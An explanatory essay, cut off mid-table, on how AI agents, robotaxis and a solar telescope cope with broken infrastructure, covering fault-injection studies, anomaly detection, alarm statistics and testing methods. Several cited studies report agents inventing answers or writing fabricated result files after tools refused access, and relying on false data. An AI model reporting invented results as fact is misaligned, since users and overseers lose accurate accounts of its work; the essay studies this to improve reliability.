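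In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate diagnosis from repair. They tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks with faults that always left a way to reach the right answer. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3%. They then took 200 of the tasks and let five models retry the ones they had failed. Ten more rounds of attempts raised success by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, compared with 25.5 to 35.5 points when the models were given a brief explanation of what was wrong with the tools.

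So the models could often repair a fault once someone told them what it was. But the experiment makes both remedies look better than they are, because the agents received help only after they had failed. In normal use, nobody knows yet which answers are wrong, and an agent that has just paid €490 will not ask to try again.

### The same error in a different place

Even when an error is explicit, a model's response can depend on where the error appears in the conversation. Woo and colleagues gave open models identical errors in different positions. When a temporary error appeared in the tool's own message, the usual place, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. When the researchers moved the error into a note in the user's message, those five nearly always tried again.

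The same change could keep a model from giving up on hopeless calls. Llama 3.3 70B correctly gave up in 95% of cases when the error stayed in its usual place. When the researchers deleted the failed call and put a note in the user's message instead, it gave up in 2%, although the note stated that retrying would not help. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model gave up every time. With a smaller Llama model, even adding "Do not call any tool again" to the note had no effect until they moved the note.

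Companies that build agents therefore influence how a model handles failure through formatting choices they may never have thought about. Iannillo and colleagues found that responses to failure also differed among three frameworks. Agents in one usually switched to another tool, while agents in the other two more often stopped using tools and answered. Of the three, LangChain kept the largest share of its normal score, but its agents also met far fewer faults than those in one of the other frameworks, so its error handling may not fully explain the result.

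Woo and colleagues turned the best format into software that detects errors and adds the note automatically. On Zhu and colleagues' tasks with explicit errors, it raised success by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. On Kraishan's tasks it made no measurable difference. The software's benefit was limited because it recognised too few errors, giving the right advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors in Zhu and colleagues' tasks. An alternative that was given the exact kind of each fault did 17 to 19 points better. Tool makers could easily supply much of that information by stating in every error whether the caller should retry, change the request or stop.

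### When the model is the part that fails

Most agents reach their language model over the internet, so the model is an infrastructure dependency too. AgentChaos, a 2026 test kit, corrupts the model's replies before they reach the agent and does not alter the tools. Its developers tested five agent systems with four models and 65 fault settings.

On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, faults cut the success rate of a system called MapCoder by 48.6 percentage points when it used Claude Sonnet 4.5. MapCoder is a pipeline in which one part plans, the next writes code and another debugs it, so a plan that stops halfway spoils every later step. AutoGen lost 19.4 points. One of its parts writes code and another runs it, which gives the system a chance to detect the damage.

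In AgentChaos, replies cut off partway did more harm than server errors, which agents usually detect and retry. Cut-off replies were also the hardest fault to trace afterwards, and existing diagnosis methods identified them only 4.3% of the time. MapCoder ranked last with all four models, but the order of the other three systems on HumanEval changed from model to model, so the figures don't support the AgentChaos documentation's claim that the ranking was identical across models.

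### Invented results

Kaynar and colleagues' study uses "fabrication" for two different failings. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up correctly, and reported revenue of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750. The agent was careless but did not invent anything. The cases where the tool refused access are more troubling. In 13 to 15% of those runs, the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported answer even though the call had returned an error and no data.

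Woo and colleagues ran a small test in which a coding agent had to fetch data, write a result file and check it with tests, but the data service refused access. The agent wrote a result file anyway in two of six runs with one Qwen model and three of six with a larger one, and it must have made up the contents. With the automatic note switched on, the agent reported the refusal in all twelve runs and wrote no files.

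An invented answer can also score well. In Iannillo and colleagues' study, one agent did a set of unit conversions from memory instead of getting them from the tool. The AI judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. Memory is a reasonable backup for converting miles to kilometres, but not for today's exchange rate. Agents invented answers nearly as often when the tools worked, so faults were not the main cause.

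When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tested how models respond to a missing image rather than a missing tool. It removed the pictures from questions about scientific charts. Its earlier model, o3, gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI trained the model on tasks whose tools were disabled or returned errors, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. The drop suggests that developers can train much of this behaviour away, at least when the problem is as obvious as a missing image.

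### What developers ask of agents

Anthropic's constitution (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, says agents can expect failed tests, refused permissions and confirmation steps that cause delays. Claude should be careful not to talk itself into a version of the task that it can finish, or to decide too readily that a safeguard doesn't apply. It may simply report that it sees no way to do the task as specified. During long jobs, it should look for ways to keep working while it waits for a person, such as by making reversible choices, and it should be most willing to pause just before a destructive step.

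OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, also requires honesty with users, including about what the model has and hasn't done. It tells agents to stay within the scope the user has agreed to and to limit side effects, especially irreversible ones. Under either document, the refund agent should not send a second €515 on a guess or tell the customer that the money is on its way without knowing that it is.

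Measured behaviour falls well short of this. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to give a correct answer in 37.1% of runs, and in about half of those it stated something wrong as fact. DeepSeek-V4 did so in about a sixth of its runs without a correct answer. Haiku 4.5 is a small Anthropic model released before the constitution, so its results may not describe current Claude models.

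The comparison also shows that such norms only cover how an agent should act once it has met an obstacle. Incomplete data doesn't look like an obstacle, so an agent can follow every rule about honesty and still report $32,000. To prevent that, developers have to set a more demanding norm that requires agents to check important results before relying on them.

### Retries, checkpoints and cross-checks

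Engineers have long had remedies for unreliable services, and most of them work better in the client than in the model's judgement. The simplest is to try again a limited number of times. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, each retry after a temporary fault had a 50% chance of success, so three retries would succeed with probability

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Retrying doesn't fix a permanent fault, and 91.3% of the faults in Iannillo and colleagues' mix were permanent. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to report faults that persist. Retries also add load to a service that is already struggling. If 1,000 agents each make one call and then retry three times, the service gets 4,000 requests. Clients should wait longer before each retry and vary the wait slightly at random, so that they don't all retry at once.

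The right number of retries depends on the fault. *Bench2Robust* (2026) separates faults that a retry can fix from those that require another tool and those the agent can't recover from. An agent that uses the same rule for all three will waste effort on some and give up on others too early.

For payments, the client can make the request safe to repeat, which engineers call idempotency. It attaches a unique number to the refund, and the payment service acts on each number only once. If the request arrives twice, the service pays the €515 once and returns the first receipt again. The client has to create the number, because if the model wrote a new one for each attempt, the service could pay the refund again. Woo and colleagues' software lacks this protection. After a temporary error, it gives the model a note that a retry should succeed, so they advise using it only for calls that are safe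 to repeat.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) states the limit of this remedy in its title. The unique number prevents a second payment, but it can't correct a refund of €490 or send the email that the agent never wrote.

A checkpoint is a saved record of the steps an agent has completed. If a job has 50 steps and the agent has a 1% chance of crashing at each one, it finishes without a crash only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. Restarting from the beginning after every crash takes about 65 steps on average, compared with about 51 when the agent resumes from its last checkpoint. Checkpoints therefore save a modest amount of work, but their bigger benefit is that the agent doesn't send refunds and emails a second time.

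However, if the agent crashes after paying but before saving the checkpoint, it will pay again when it resumes, so it still needs the unique number. A checkpoint also preserves errors. If the agent saved the booking without the insurance, it will resume with the same €490.

Only a cross-check between figures from different sources can catch a silent fault of that kind. The client could compare the sum of the items with the amount the customer originally paid, and stop the refund when €490 doesn't match €515.

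Kaynar and colleagues built a more general checker. One part follows the agent's steps and warns it when it gets stuck. Another uses ordinary code to test whether the figures in the final answer appear in the tools' output, and recalculates totals and averages. The checker raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version, which only asked a language model whether each answer was fabricated, rejected almost as many correct answers as wrong ones.

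The code is good at catching figures that have no source. It would struggle to catch the error in the $32,000 total because it recalculates the total from the rows the agent received, and those rows add up to $32,000. To detect the missing half, it would need the expected number of rows.

An agent that cross-checks its sources also has to decide what to do when two of them disagree. Tian and colleagues included such conflicts in their tests, and their best model solved 46% of them. For a refund, sending any mismatch to a person is safer than letting the agent pick the figure it finds more convincing.

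### A telescope with four levels of fallback

The remaining remedy is a simpler backup that takes over when the agent can't work. *JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a solar telescope on China's coast, where the network may be unreliable. Three agents assess image quality, clouds and solar activity, and a language model combines their advice and decides what to observe.

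| Level | Situation | What chooses the observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything works | A language model reached over the network |
| 1 | The network is down | A smaller model at the station |
| 2 | The local model fails too | The telescope's older rule-based scheduler |
| 3 | The scheduler fails | People |

At Level 1, the three agents stop giving advice and send plain summaries of their data, which they can produce in under a tenth of a second without a language model. The system moves down after a few failed connection checks and returns to Level 0 after a single successful call to the remote model. Neither change requires a restart.

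The design has two strengths. The rule-based scheduler predates the AI and had already helped run the telescope for two and a half years, so the most important backup is also the best tested. Separate software also checks every command the language model proposes against physical limits, with electronic cut-outs and mechanical stops as further backups. These protections work even if the model is wrong or the network is down.

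Level 1 is much weaker. Tong and colleagues have not yet benchmarked the local model, because the station is still waiting for the hardware to run it. The system also switches to the scheduler only if that model fails outright, such as by crashing. If the model keeps running but produces poor plans, the better-tested scheduler could go unused for as long as the network is down.

Tong and colleagues argue that the system can never become less capable than the automation it replaced, because every command must pass the safety checks. This holds for protecting the telescope from damage, but not for the quality of its observations. If the model wrongly predicts clouds and pauses observations during a solar flare, the command passes the safety checks but the telescope misses the flare. Until someone compares the local model's plans with the scheduler's, it would be better to go straight from Level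 0 to Level 2.

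## How can a system tell that its surroundings have broken down?

The solar telescope can fall back to its older scheduler only because a small program keeps checking whether the remote language model is responding. A robotaxi at an unlit traffic signal has a harder job, because its camera image is the same whether the signal has a blown fuse or half the city has lost power.

The car should treat that intersection as an all-way stop in both cases, so the difference hardly matters there. It matters afterward, when the car needs to know whether to expect an answer from remote assistance and the company has to decide whether to keep taking passengers. A single dark signal is routine, but forty in ten minutes means there is a blackout. If unrelated faults darken an average of one signal every ten minutes in the area a fleet covers, the chance that they darken forty in a given ten minutes is below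 one in 10⁴⁸.

But no single car meets all forty. Each meets one or two, and if its software judges every crossing separately, the fleet can make forty correct decisions without anyone detecting the blackout. A person or a system has to keep count across the fleet. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 survey, recommends that monitors detect both individual unusual inputs and shifts in the data as a whole. It also recommends that they track the context, the flow of data and the model's response time, as well as the sensor readings.

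### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

Most research on detecting a single odd input is called out-of-distribution detection, where the "distribution" is the pattern of inputs in a model's training data. A detector scores how unusual each new input is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more abnormal inputs but also causes more false alarms.

Researchers usually report two figures for a detector. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The second is the share of normal inputs that set off an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal ones.

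Many detectors reuse a classifier trained for another task. They measure how unsure the classifier is of its answer, or how far its internal representation of the input lies from its representations of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measurement shows whether the input comes from a changed world. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used it to detect pictures of dogs. The distance method scored 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed to learn how a dog differs from a cat. Larger models, groups of models and training on examples of odd images did not remove the problem.

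A network trained only to tell red, amber and green apart could fail in the same way. If low sun reflects off the lens of a dead signal, the network might classify the signal as green with high confidence, and a detector that relies on that confidence would not flag the error.

### Why no detector works for every change

A detector usually has to learn from normal data alone, because nobody has recordings of every possible breakdown. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that this limits any non-trivial family of detectors: no algorithm can approach the best achievable error for every possible kind of abnormal data, even as its supply of normal data grows.

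The proof turns on inputs that can occur both on normal days and on abnormal ones. Let α be the weight given to mistakes on abnormal inputs. Fang and colleagues show that learning can succeed only if, for every α,

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on normal inputs + α × lowest error on abnormal inputs

Suppose the detector's only input is a picture of one dark signal, which looks the same on a normal day with a blown fuse as it does in a blackout. A detector that always answers "normal" makes no mistakes on normal days, and one that always answers "blackout" makes none in blackouts, so both errors on the right side of the condition are zero. But no single detector avoids both mistakes, so the left side is above zero and the condition fails. The best answer depends on how common blackouts are, which recordings of normal days don't show.

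Fang and colleagues also proved that, under some conditions, a system can't learn to detect abnormal inputs even when they never overlap with normal ones. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learning, which turns several of the negative results into positive ones, but detection can still be unlearnable even when the inputs don't overlap.

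These theorems don't rule out a good blackout detector. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when the abnormal images differ clearly from the normal ones in both content and style. Designers therefore have to say which changes they want to detect. A detector that works well for dark signals may be useless for a frozen camera, so somebody has to test it on each.

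### What recent tests found

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated lunar lander flown by a trained controller. The table lists six of the faults, each with the detector that ranked it best.

| Fault | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings that drop to zero | 0.998 | 0% |
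| An engine command that sticks | 0.919 | 51% |
| A gradual change in how the craft moves | 0.869 | 49% |
| Readings that arrive late | 0.697 | 85% |
| A main engine that responds differently | 0.636 | 88% |

The detectors did best on noise and missing values, which a simple range check might also catch. They did badly on late readings, a silent fault because every value was correct a moment earlier. With its alarm threshold set on normal flights, the best detector for late readings took an average of 323 of the remaining 334 steps to detect the fault, so it probably raised no alarm in most flights. No detector was best on every fault.

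Detection methods have similar trouble with real images. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 methods, partly on photographs of skin lesions that doctors had marked with ink. Most methods detected ink more easily when its colour resembled the lesion's. On green, purple and black ink, none of the 40 scored above 0.75 with the main network tested. Yet purple ink cut the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by nine. These results suggest that a detector attached to a model can miss features the model has learned to ignore.

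An outage is also likely to cause several input problems at once, such as darkness, glare and lost data. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested eight standard methods for detecting unfamiliar images when the images were also corrupted. When set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the methods raised false alarms on 77 to 85% of the familiar ones.

Engineers can't assume that last year's best detector is still the best. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that replacing only the underlying model changed the best detector in seven of 13 settings. *ODP-Bench* (2025) used 1,444 models and 29 datasets to test methods for a related task, predicting how accurate a model will be on changed data. The methods worked for some changes, such as artificial corruption, but not for every complex real-world change.

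In all these results, the detector judges inputs one at a time or in a short window. A blackout affects many cars for hours, which gives a detector much more evidence.

### Adding up requests for help

Waymo's alert for surges in requests about dark signals needs some rule for what counts as a surge. A standard one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total S, and each minute it adds the number of requests x and subtracts a fixed allowance k:

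S = max(0, S + x − k)

The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h. The allowance is larger than the usual number of requests, so S keeps falling back to zero on a normal day. In an outage, requests exceed the allowance minute after minute, so S climbs.

Suppose a fleet normally sends 4 requests a minute and would send 12 in an outage. If requests arrive independently of one another, the best allowance is

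k = (12 − 4) / ln(12 / 4) ≈ 7.3

With h = 20, a run of minutes might look like this:

| Minute | Requests | S | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Normal |
| 2 | 9 | 1.7 | Normal, but busy |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Normal |
| 4 | 11 | 3.7 | Outage begins |
| 5 | 14 | 10.4 | |
| 6 | 10 | 13.1 | |
| 7 | 13 | 18.8 | |
| 8 | 12 | 23.5 | Alarm |

The alarm goes off in the fifth minute of the outage. Minute 6, with 10 requests, is barely busier than minute 2, when nothing was wrong, but the busy minutes now come in a row.

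Raising h delays the alarm but makes false alarms rarer. During the outage, S rises by an average of 4.7 a minute, so the delay grows in proportion to h. The average time between false alarms grows exponentially with h, and in this example it is at least 3^h minutes.

| Threshold h | Delay at 12 requests a minute | Average time between false alarms, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 minutes | 4 hours |
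| 10 | 3 minutes | 41 days |
| 15 | 4 minutes | 27 years |
| 20 | 5 minutes | 6,600 years |

A rule that checked each minute separately would need a threshold of 22 requests to make false alarms about as rare as in the last row. An outage with 12 requests a minute would take an average of two and three-quarter hours to reach it.

The figure of 6,600 years is not realistic, however, because it assumes that the normal rate is always 4 requests a minute and that requests are unrelated. A concert or a closed road can make dozens of cars request help at once. If a busy evening brings 8 requests a minute, S rises by 0.7 a minute and the alarm sounds after 29 minutes even though nothing has broken. The alarm is also slower if an outage is milder than the designers expected. It takes about 12 minutes at 9 requests a minute and may take hours at 7.

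*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) gives the example of a car that drives from a busy city centre to the airport. Its predictions of where other road users will go are often wrong downtown and usually right on the highway, so no single threshold suits both. The paper's detector estimates whether errors are currently in a high or low phase and sets its threshold to match. In simulations where such phases lasted for a while, it cut the delay by 30 to 40%, compared with 4% where the phase never changed. A robotaxi company could more simply set k by district and hour of the day.

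Adding up evidence over time also improved detection in recordings of real traffic. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitored the errors of two programs that predict how nearby vehicles will move. They shifted the recorded paths by about half a metre on average, enough to more than double the prediction error. Across three datasets, methods that scored each moment alone had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.74, compared with 0.69 to 0.82 for a classic cumulative sum and 0.84 to 0.93 for their own method, which adds up evidence over blocks of readings. When set to catch 95% of the shifts, their method raised false alarms on 24 to 39% of normal data. The shifts were simulated and deliberately subtle, so a citywide power cut should be easier to detect.

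In Mittag and colleagues' lunar lander, by contrast, the cumulative sum came last of the eight detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.495. Its score tended to rise even during fault-free flights, probably because a lander's speed and height change throughout a normal descent and the sum compared them with a fixed average. How well a cumulative sum works depends on the measurement it tracks, and requests per minute suit it because their normal level is fairly steady or at least predictable.

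### A dead service and a slow one

Counting requests works only while requests arrive. When a connection drops, the system receives nothing, which can have more than one cause. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) studied networks in which a message can take any length of time to arrive. On such a network, a car can't distinguish a dead server from a very slow one, because the reply may still be on its way however long the car has waited.

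Inside a single machine, engineers can guarantee a maximum delay, so a message that hasn't arrived by then proves that something has failed. Mobile networks and the internet have no such guaranteed limit, so a system that times out may have stopped waiting for a message that was only late.

Chandra and Toueg accepted that a system would sometimes mistake a working computer for a crashed one, and designed around those mistakes. In the scheme they outline, every computer regularly sends the others a message saying it is running. If computer A receives nothing from B within a set time, it adds B to a list of suspects. If a message from B then arrives, A takes B off the list and waits longer for it in future. On many real networks, these longer waits eventually end false suspicions, but they also make A slower to detect a real crash.

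They then showed that a group of computers can still reach agreement with a detector that never stops making mistakes, as long as it eventually suspects every crashed computer and eventually stops suspecting at least one working computer. If the detector doesn't meet both conditions, the computers may never decide, but they won't make conflicting decisions.

Outside the laboratory, too, a false suspicion of failure should cause nothing worse than a delay. A robotaxi that wrongly concludes its server is dead and waits in a side street delays its passenger by a few minutes. A refund agent that pays again after a timeout breaks this principle, because the first payment may have gone through.

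### Switching down and switching back

Once a system decides that a service is down, it needs a rule for deciding when the service is back. Tong and colleagues set the telescope's software to switch down after three failed calls in a row, each with a five-second timeout, and to return after one success. Requiring three failures is sensible because it keeps a single slow reply from triggering a switch. If 1% of calls timed out at random, three in a row would happen about once in a million tries.

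The trouble comes when the network works only intermittently. Suppose the software makes one call a minute, and half of the calls fail at random. Three failures in a row take an average of 14 calls, but a success takes an average of only two. The telescope would therefore leave its normal mode and return to it about 90 times a day. It would also spend seven-eighths of the time in that mode, relying on a service that fails half the time.

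A stricter condition for return reduces the switching. Here the rule for going down stays the same:

| Successes in a row needed to return | Average time in fallback while half the calls fail | Round trips a day | Wait once the network is sound again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 90 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 62 minutes | 19 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 34 hours | Fewer than 1 | 10 minutes |

If the system requires ten successes before leaving fallback, it spends nearly all of an unstable period in fallback and stays there only nine extra minutes after the network recovers. Engineers call this gap between the conditions for entering and leaving fallback hysteresis. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 uses the same gap to keep the boiler from starting and stopping every minute.

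The loose rule may do little harm on the telescope, but it would be dangerous in a robotaxi, which would leave the kerb after each successful call and pull over again after three failures. The successful call should also resemble the work the service is about to do, because a short test message may get through on a link that can't carry video to a remote assistant.

The cumulative sum also needs a rule for deciding when an outage is over. If S keeps growing during a three-hour outage, it reaches about 850. It then falls by only 3.3 a minute once the power returns, so the alarm would continue for more than four hours. Guo and Su instead reset their sums to zero after each alarm. A company could then start a second sum in the opposite direction, adding k − x each minute. With the same threshold of 20, the company would declare the outage over after about seven normal minutes.

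### The car, the fleet and the electricity company

Evidence of a breakdown can come from the car, the rest of the fleet, or outside organisations such as the electricity company or the city.

| Source | What it is good for | What it can miss | If the car loses its connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's sensors and memory | Dark signals and failed calls on its own route | Everything out of view | Still works |
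| Pooled reports from the fleet | Patterns across a city | Districts with no cars, and errors that all the cars share | The car can't receive them |
| Notices from a utility or city | Causes, affected areas and planned cuts | Faults that nobody has reported yet | Only stored notices remain |

A car on its own can do better than the forty-signal example suggests, as long as it remembers what it has passed. Say that one signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day and nine in ten are dark in a blackout, and that the car has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being in a blackout area. A dark signal is 900 times as likely in a blackout as on a normal day, so the first one raises the odds to

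(1 / 2,000) × 900 = 0.45

which is a probability of about 31%. A second dark signal multiplies the odds by 900 again, and the probability passes 99%. This assumes that the two signals fail independently on a normal day. Neighbouring signals may share a cable, so the car should give more weight to dark signals several blocks apart, or to dark street lights and shop windows.

Pooled reports are faster because forty cars cover more ground than one, but the reports aren't independent, because the cars share software. If low sun makes that software misread working signals as dark, every westbound car may send the same false report. A notice from the electricity company would expose the mistake, since it doesn't depend on the cars' cameras. Such notices can also be wrong, as PG&E's repair estimates were in San Francisco.

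If cars lose their connection, the company can often infer the cause from where and when they dropped out. If forty cars in one district lose contact within a minute, a mast has probably failed. If cars in every city lose contact together, the company's own servers are the more likely cause. The cars can't make this comparison because they have only their sensors and whatever the company sent them earlier. This is a good reason to send every car storm warnings and notices of planned power cuts in advance.

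A car can also act on signs that conditions are getting worse. Ferreira and Fallahi describe research in which a vehicle monitors the limits of its operational design domain and reduces its functions as it approaches one, before its driving becomes unsafe. For connectivity, that could mean leaving an elevated road when replies slow down rather than when they stop.

### When most alarms are false

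The 1 in 2,000 figure affected the result of the car's calculation as much as the dark signals did. Developers often leave such a figure out when they describe how good a detector is, which can be badly misleading.

Suppose an outage begins in one hour out of every 2,000, or about four times a year. A detector catches 99% of outages and raises a false alarm in only 1% of normal hours. In 2,000 hours it will raise about one true alarm and 20 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

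0.99 / (0.99 + 19.99) ≈ 4.7%

Staff who have answered 20 false alarms since the last real one will probably be slow to answer the next.

Benchmarks tend to hide this because they often contain a far larger share of abnormal data than normal life does. Mittag and colleagues, for example, compared equal numbers of faulty and normal moments. In Guo and Su's 2025 tests, abnormal events were rare. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.93 with one of the two prediction programs, but its precision, the share of alarms that were real, averaged only about 11% across the possible thresholds. An ordinary cumulative sum averaged about 5%.

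A company can improve these odds by requiring a second source to agree. If the second source detects 90% of outages, has a 1% false alarm rate, and makes mistakes independently of the first, both will raise a false alarm in only one normal hour out of 10,000. About 82% of joint alarms will be real. But the pair will miss 11% of outages, compared with 1% for the first detector alone. The company also needs to check that the mistakes are independent, since a big concert can raise the number of help requests and slow down the mobile network at the same time.

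Outside notices also help by changing the starting odds. If a storm raises the chance of an outage to one hour in 20, the original detector's alarms are right 84% of the time. A company could therefore act on a single alarm during a storm and wait for a second source on a calm day.

It can also match its response to the probability that the alarm is real. At 4.7%, suspending every ride makes sense only if ignoring a real outage does about 20 times as much harm as a needless suspension. Phoning the electricity company, calling in extra assistants and holding back the cars that are about to leave the depot each take a few minutes. If the second source then confirms the outage, the response has already begun.

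## How can behaviour under infrastructure failure be tested?

Waiting for outages is too slow a way for a company to learn how its fleet or detectors cope with them. A city with four outages a year would take 25 years to have 100. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between AI agents, gives the usual reasons for causing failures on purpose: many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Engineers have five main ways to do this, which differ in how much of the test is real.

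### From a simulator to a closed street

The cheapest way to test this behaviour is to switch off dependencies in a simulator. A company can simulate thousands of blackouts overnight, including ones too dangerous to cause in reality, such as the loss of every traffic signal at rush hour. But a simulator contains only the dependencies and delays its builders put in. If assistants in a simulated San Francisco had always answered within seconds, the simulated Waymo cars would have crossed the dark intersections without trouble. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida argues that companies need to go beyond today's digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of real places or machines.

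Engineers can also inject faults into a running copy of the service. They run the real programs on separate machines, then delay a message, cut a connection or return a false value. This exposes mistakes that a simulator might not contain, such as a timeout of 30 seconds where the designers intended three seconds. It doesn't show what happens under full load unless the testers reproduce that load, and it covers only the faults they list. Because people report some faults more often than others, Iannillo and colleagues describe their tool as a stress test and warn against using it to certify an agent.

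Chaos engineers cause failures in the live service. Gupta traces the practice to Netflix's "Simian Army", a set of programs that did this systematically. Amazon and Microsoft have adopted it too, according to *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025), which describes a system that uses language models to run the whole process. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short statement of the method, sets out four steps. For a robotaxi company they might look like this:

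1. Choose a measurement that shows normal service, such as completed trips per hour.
2. Predict that it will stay the same in two groups of cars, only one of which will experience the fault.
3. Cause the fault in that group, for example by cutting ten empty cars on quiet streets off from the company's servers.
4. Look for a difference between the groups.

Chaos engineering can reveal interactions that nobody thought to simulate, because the traffic, the staff and the other software are all real. But chaos engineers have to limit the harm they cause, or the "blast radius", which makes the method weak on common-cause failures, where one fault affects many cars at once. In an experiment involving only ten cars, all of them could probably find a kerb and their requests for help wouldn't create a queue, so it would have missed what went wrong in both Wuhan and San Francisco. Experiments on the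 road are also more dangerous than Netflix's, because a stalled car can hold up an ambulance, while a failed Netflix experiment only interrupts some viewers' films.

A tabletop exercise tests people and plans. Staff from the company, the fire department and the 911 centre meet, an organiser describes an emergency, and each person explains what they would do. This can reveal that nobody on the night shift has the authority to suspend the service, but it is a poor way to learn how long things take, since people tend to describe the procedure as it should work. A company could sincerely promise to answer its hotline within a minute, and the exercise would not uncover a delay like the 53-minute call. SFMTA notes that planners often build these exercises from reviews of past events, which is hard to do while companies keep the length and location of stoppages confidential.

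The most realistic test puts real cars and responders on closed roads. Koopman told Yoshida that the December blackout was a warning before the next major earthquake, and proposed "a full-dress rehearsal in San Francisco". Some cities already do part of this. *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (Leh, 2026) describes emergency crews practising with Tesla's driverless cars before storms in September. A drill can show whether a firefighter can move a car in the dark, or whether the car follows an officer's hand signals. But drills are expensive, so a company will hold very few, and everyone involved knows that the emergency is coming.

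### What to measure

The simplest measure is how much of its normal performance a system keeps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define fault robustness as

R = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% with faults has a ratio of 0.75. One that completes 40% normally and 36% with faults has a higher ratio, 0.9, although it is less useful in both conditions. Testers should therefore publish both completion rates as well as the ratio. They should also test at several fault rates, because a test at only one can miss a sudden collapse like that of the assistants' queue in San Francisco.

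Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models by injecting faults with a probability of 20%, and most agents scored near the maximum. The team cautions that the changes it tested cover only some of what agents meet in practice. Since agents did much worse in studies with silent faults, this test was probably so easy that it couldn't distinguish good agents from bad ones.

Other measures depend on what the system does.

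| Measure | For a robotaxi fleet | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first dark signals to the alarm | From the incomplete reply to the first check |
| Time to reach a safe state | Until every affected car is out of traffic | Until the agent stops sending payments |
| Harm to others | Minutes lost by ambulances and buses | Money that customers lose or wait for |
| Honesty of reports | Whether the app shows a stuck trip as active | Whether the email claims a full refund |
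| Quality of recovery | Cars still stuck after the power returns | Refunds still missing or paid twice |

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring an agent's whole run, not just its result. An agent that pays a customer twice and then takes one payment back leaves correct records, but the customer may have spent the money in between.

The same review points out that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, which makes averages misleading. Here are two invented robotaxi fleets, with the share of normal service that each keeps in five tests:

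| Test | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow network | 80% | 95% |
| Dark signals | 75% | 95% |
| Outdated map | 80% | 95% |
| Depot without power | 75% | 90% |
| All four together | 65% | 0% |
| Average | 75% | 75% |

Fleet B does better in four of the five tests, so a company that tested one fault at a time would choose it, even though the fleet would stop completely in a blackout.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time can cause a disaster in the other 1%. But their separate safety score can also hide rare, serious violations. They multiply the share of runs with a violation by the average severity, then subtract the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of runs therefore scores 0.99, the same as one with serious violations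 in 1%, so the results need to report the worst case separately.

### When a fault test counts as evidence

A score, good or bad, is little evidence of how a system handles failure if the fault had no effect. Testers need to know whether the fault reached the system, whether it mattered to the task, and whether the outcome would have been different without it. Some of the agent experiments described earlier did not meet this standard, because the fault sometimes changed nothing or affected a call that may not have mattered.

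The first condition is the easiest to check. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records the type and details of every injected fault, such as the length of a delay, in the log of the affected step. This record should appear only in the log, because it would reveal the test to an agent that could read it.

In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed a test to meet all three conditions. The test simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, with 30 cases for each of four silent faults. Reviewers checked that the false information mattered to the task, and each agent had to solve the task without the fault before it faced the faulty version. The five agents ran on two DeepSeek models, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The fault reached the agent in 1,189 of 1,191 runs.

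| False information | What contradicts it | Runs in which the agent relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| A return flight dated too early | The outbound date, in the same reply | 149 of 149 |
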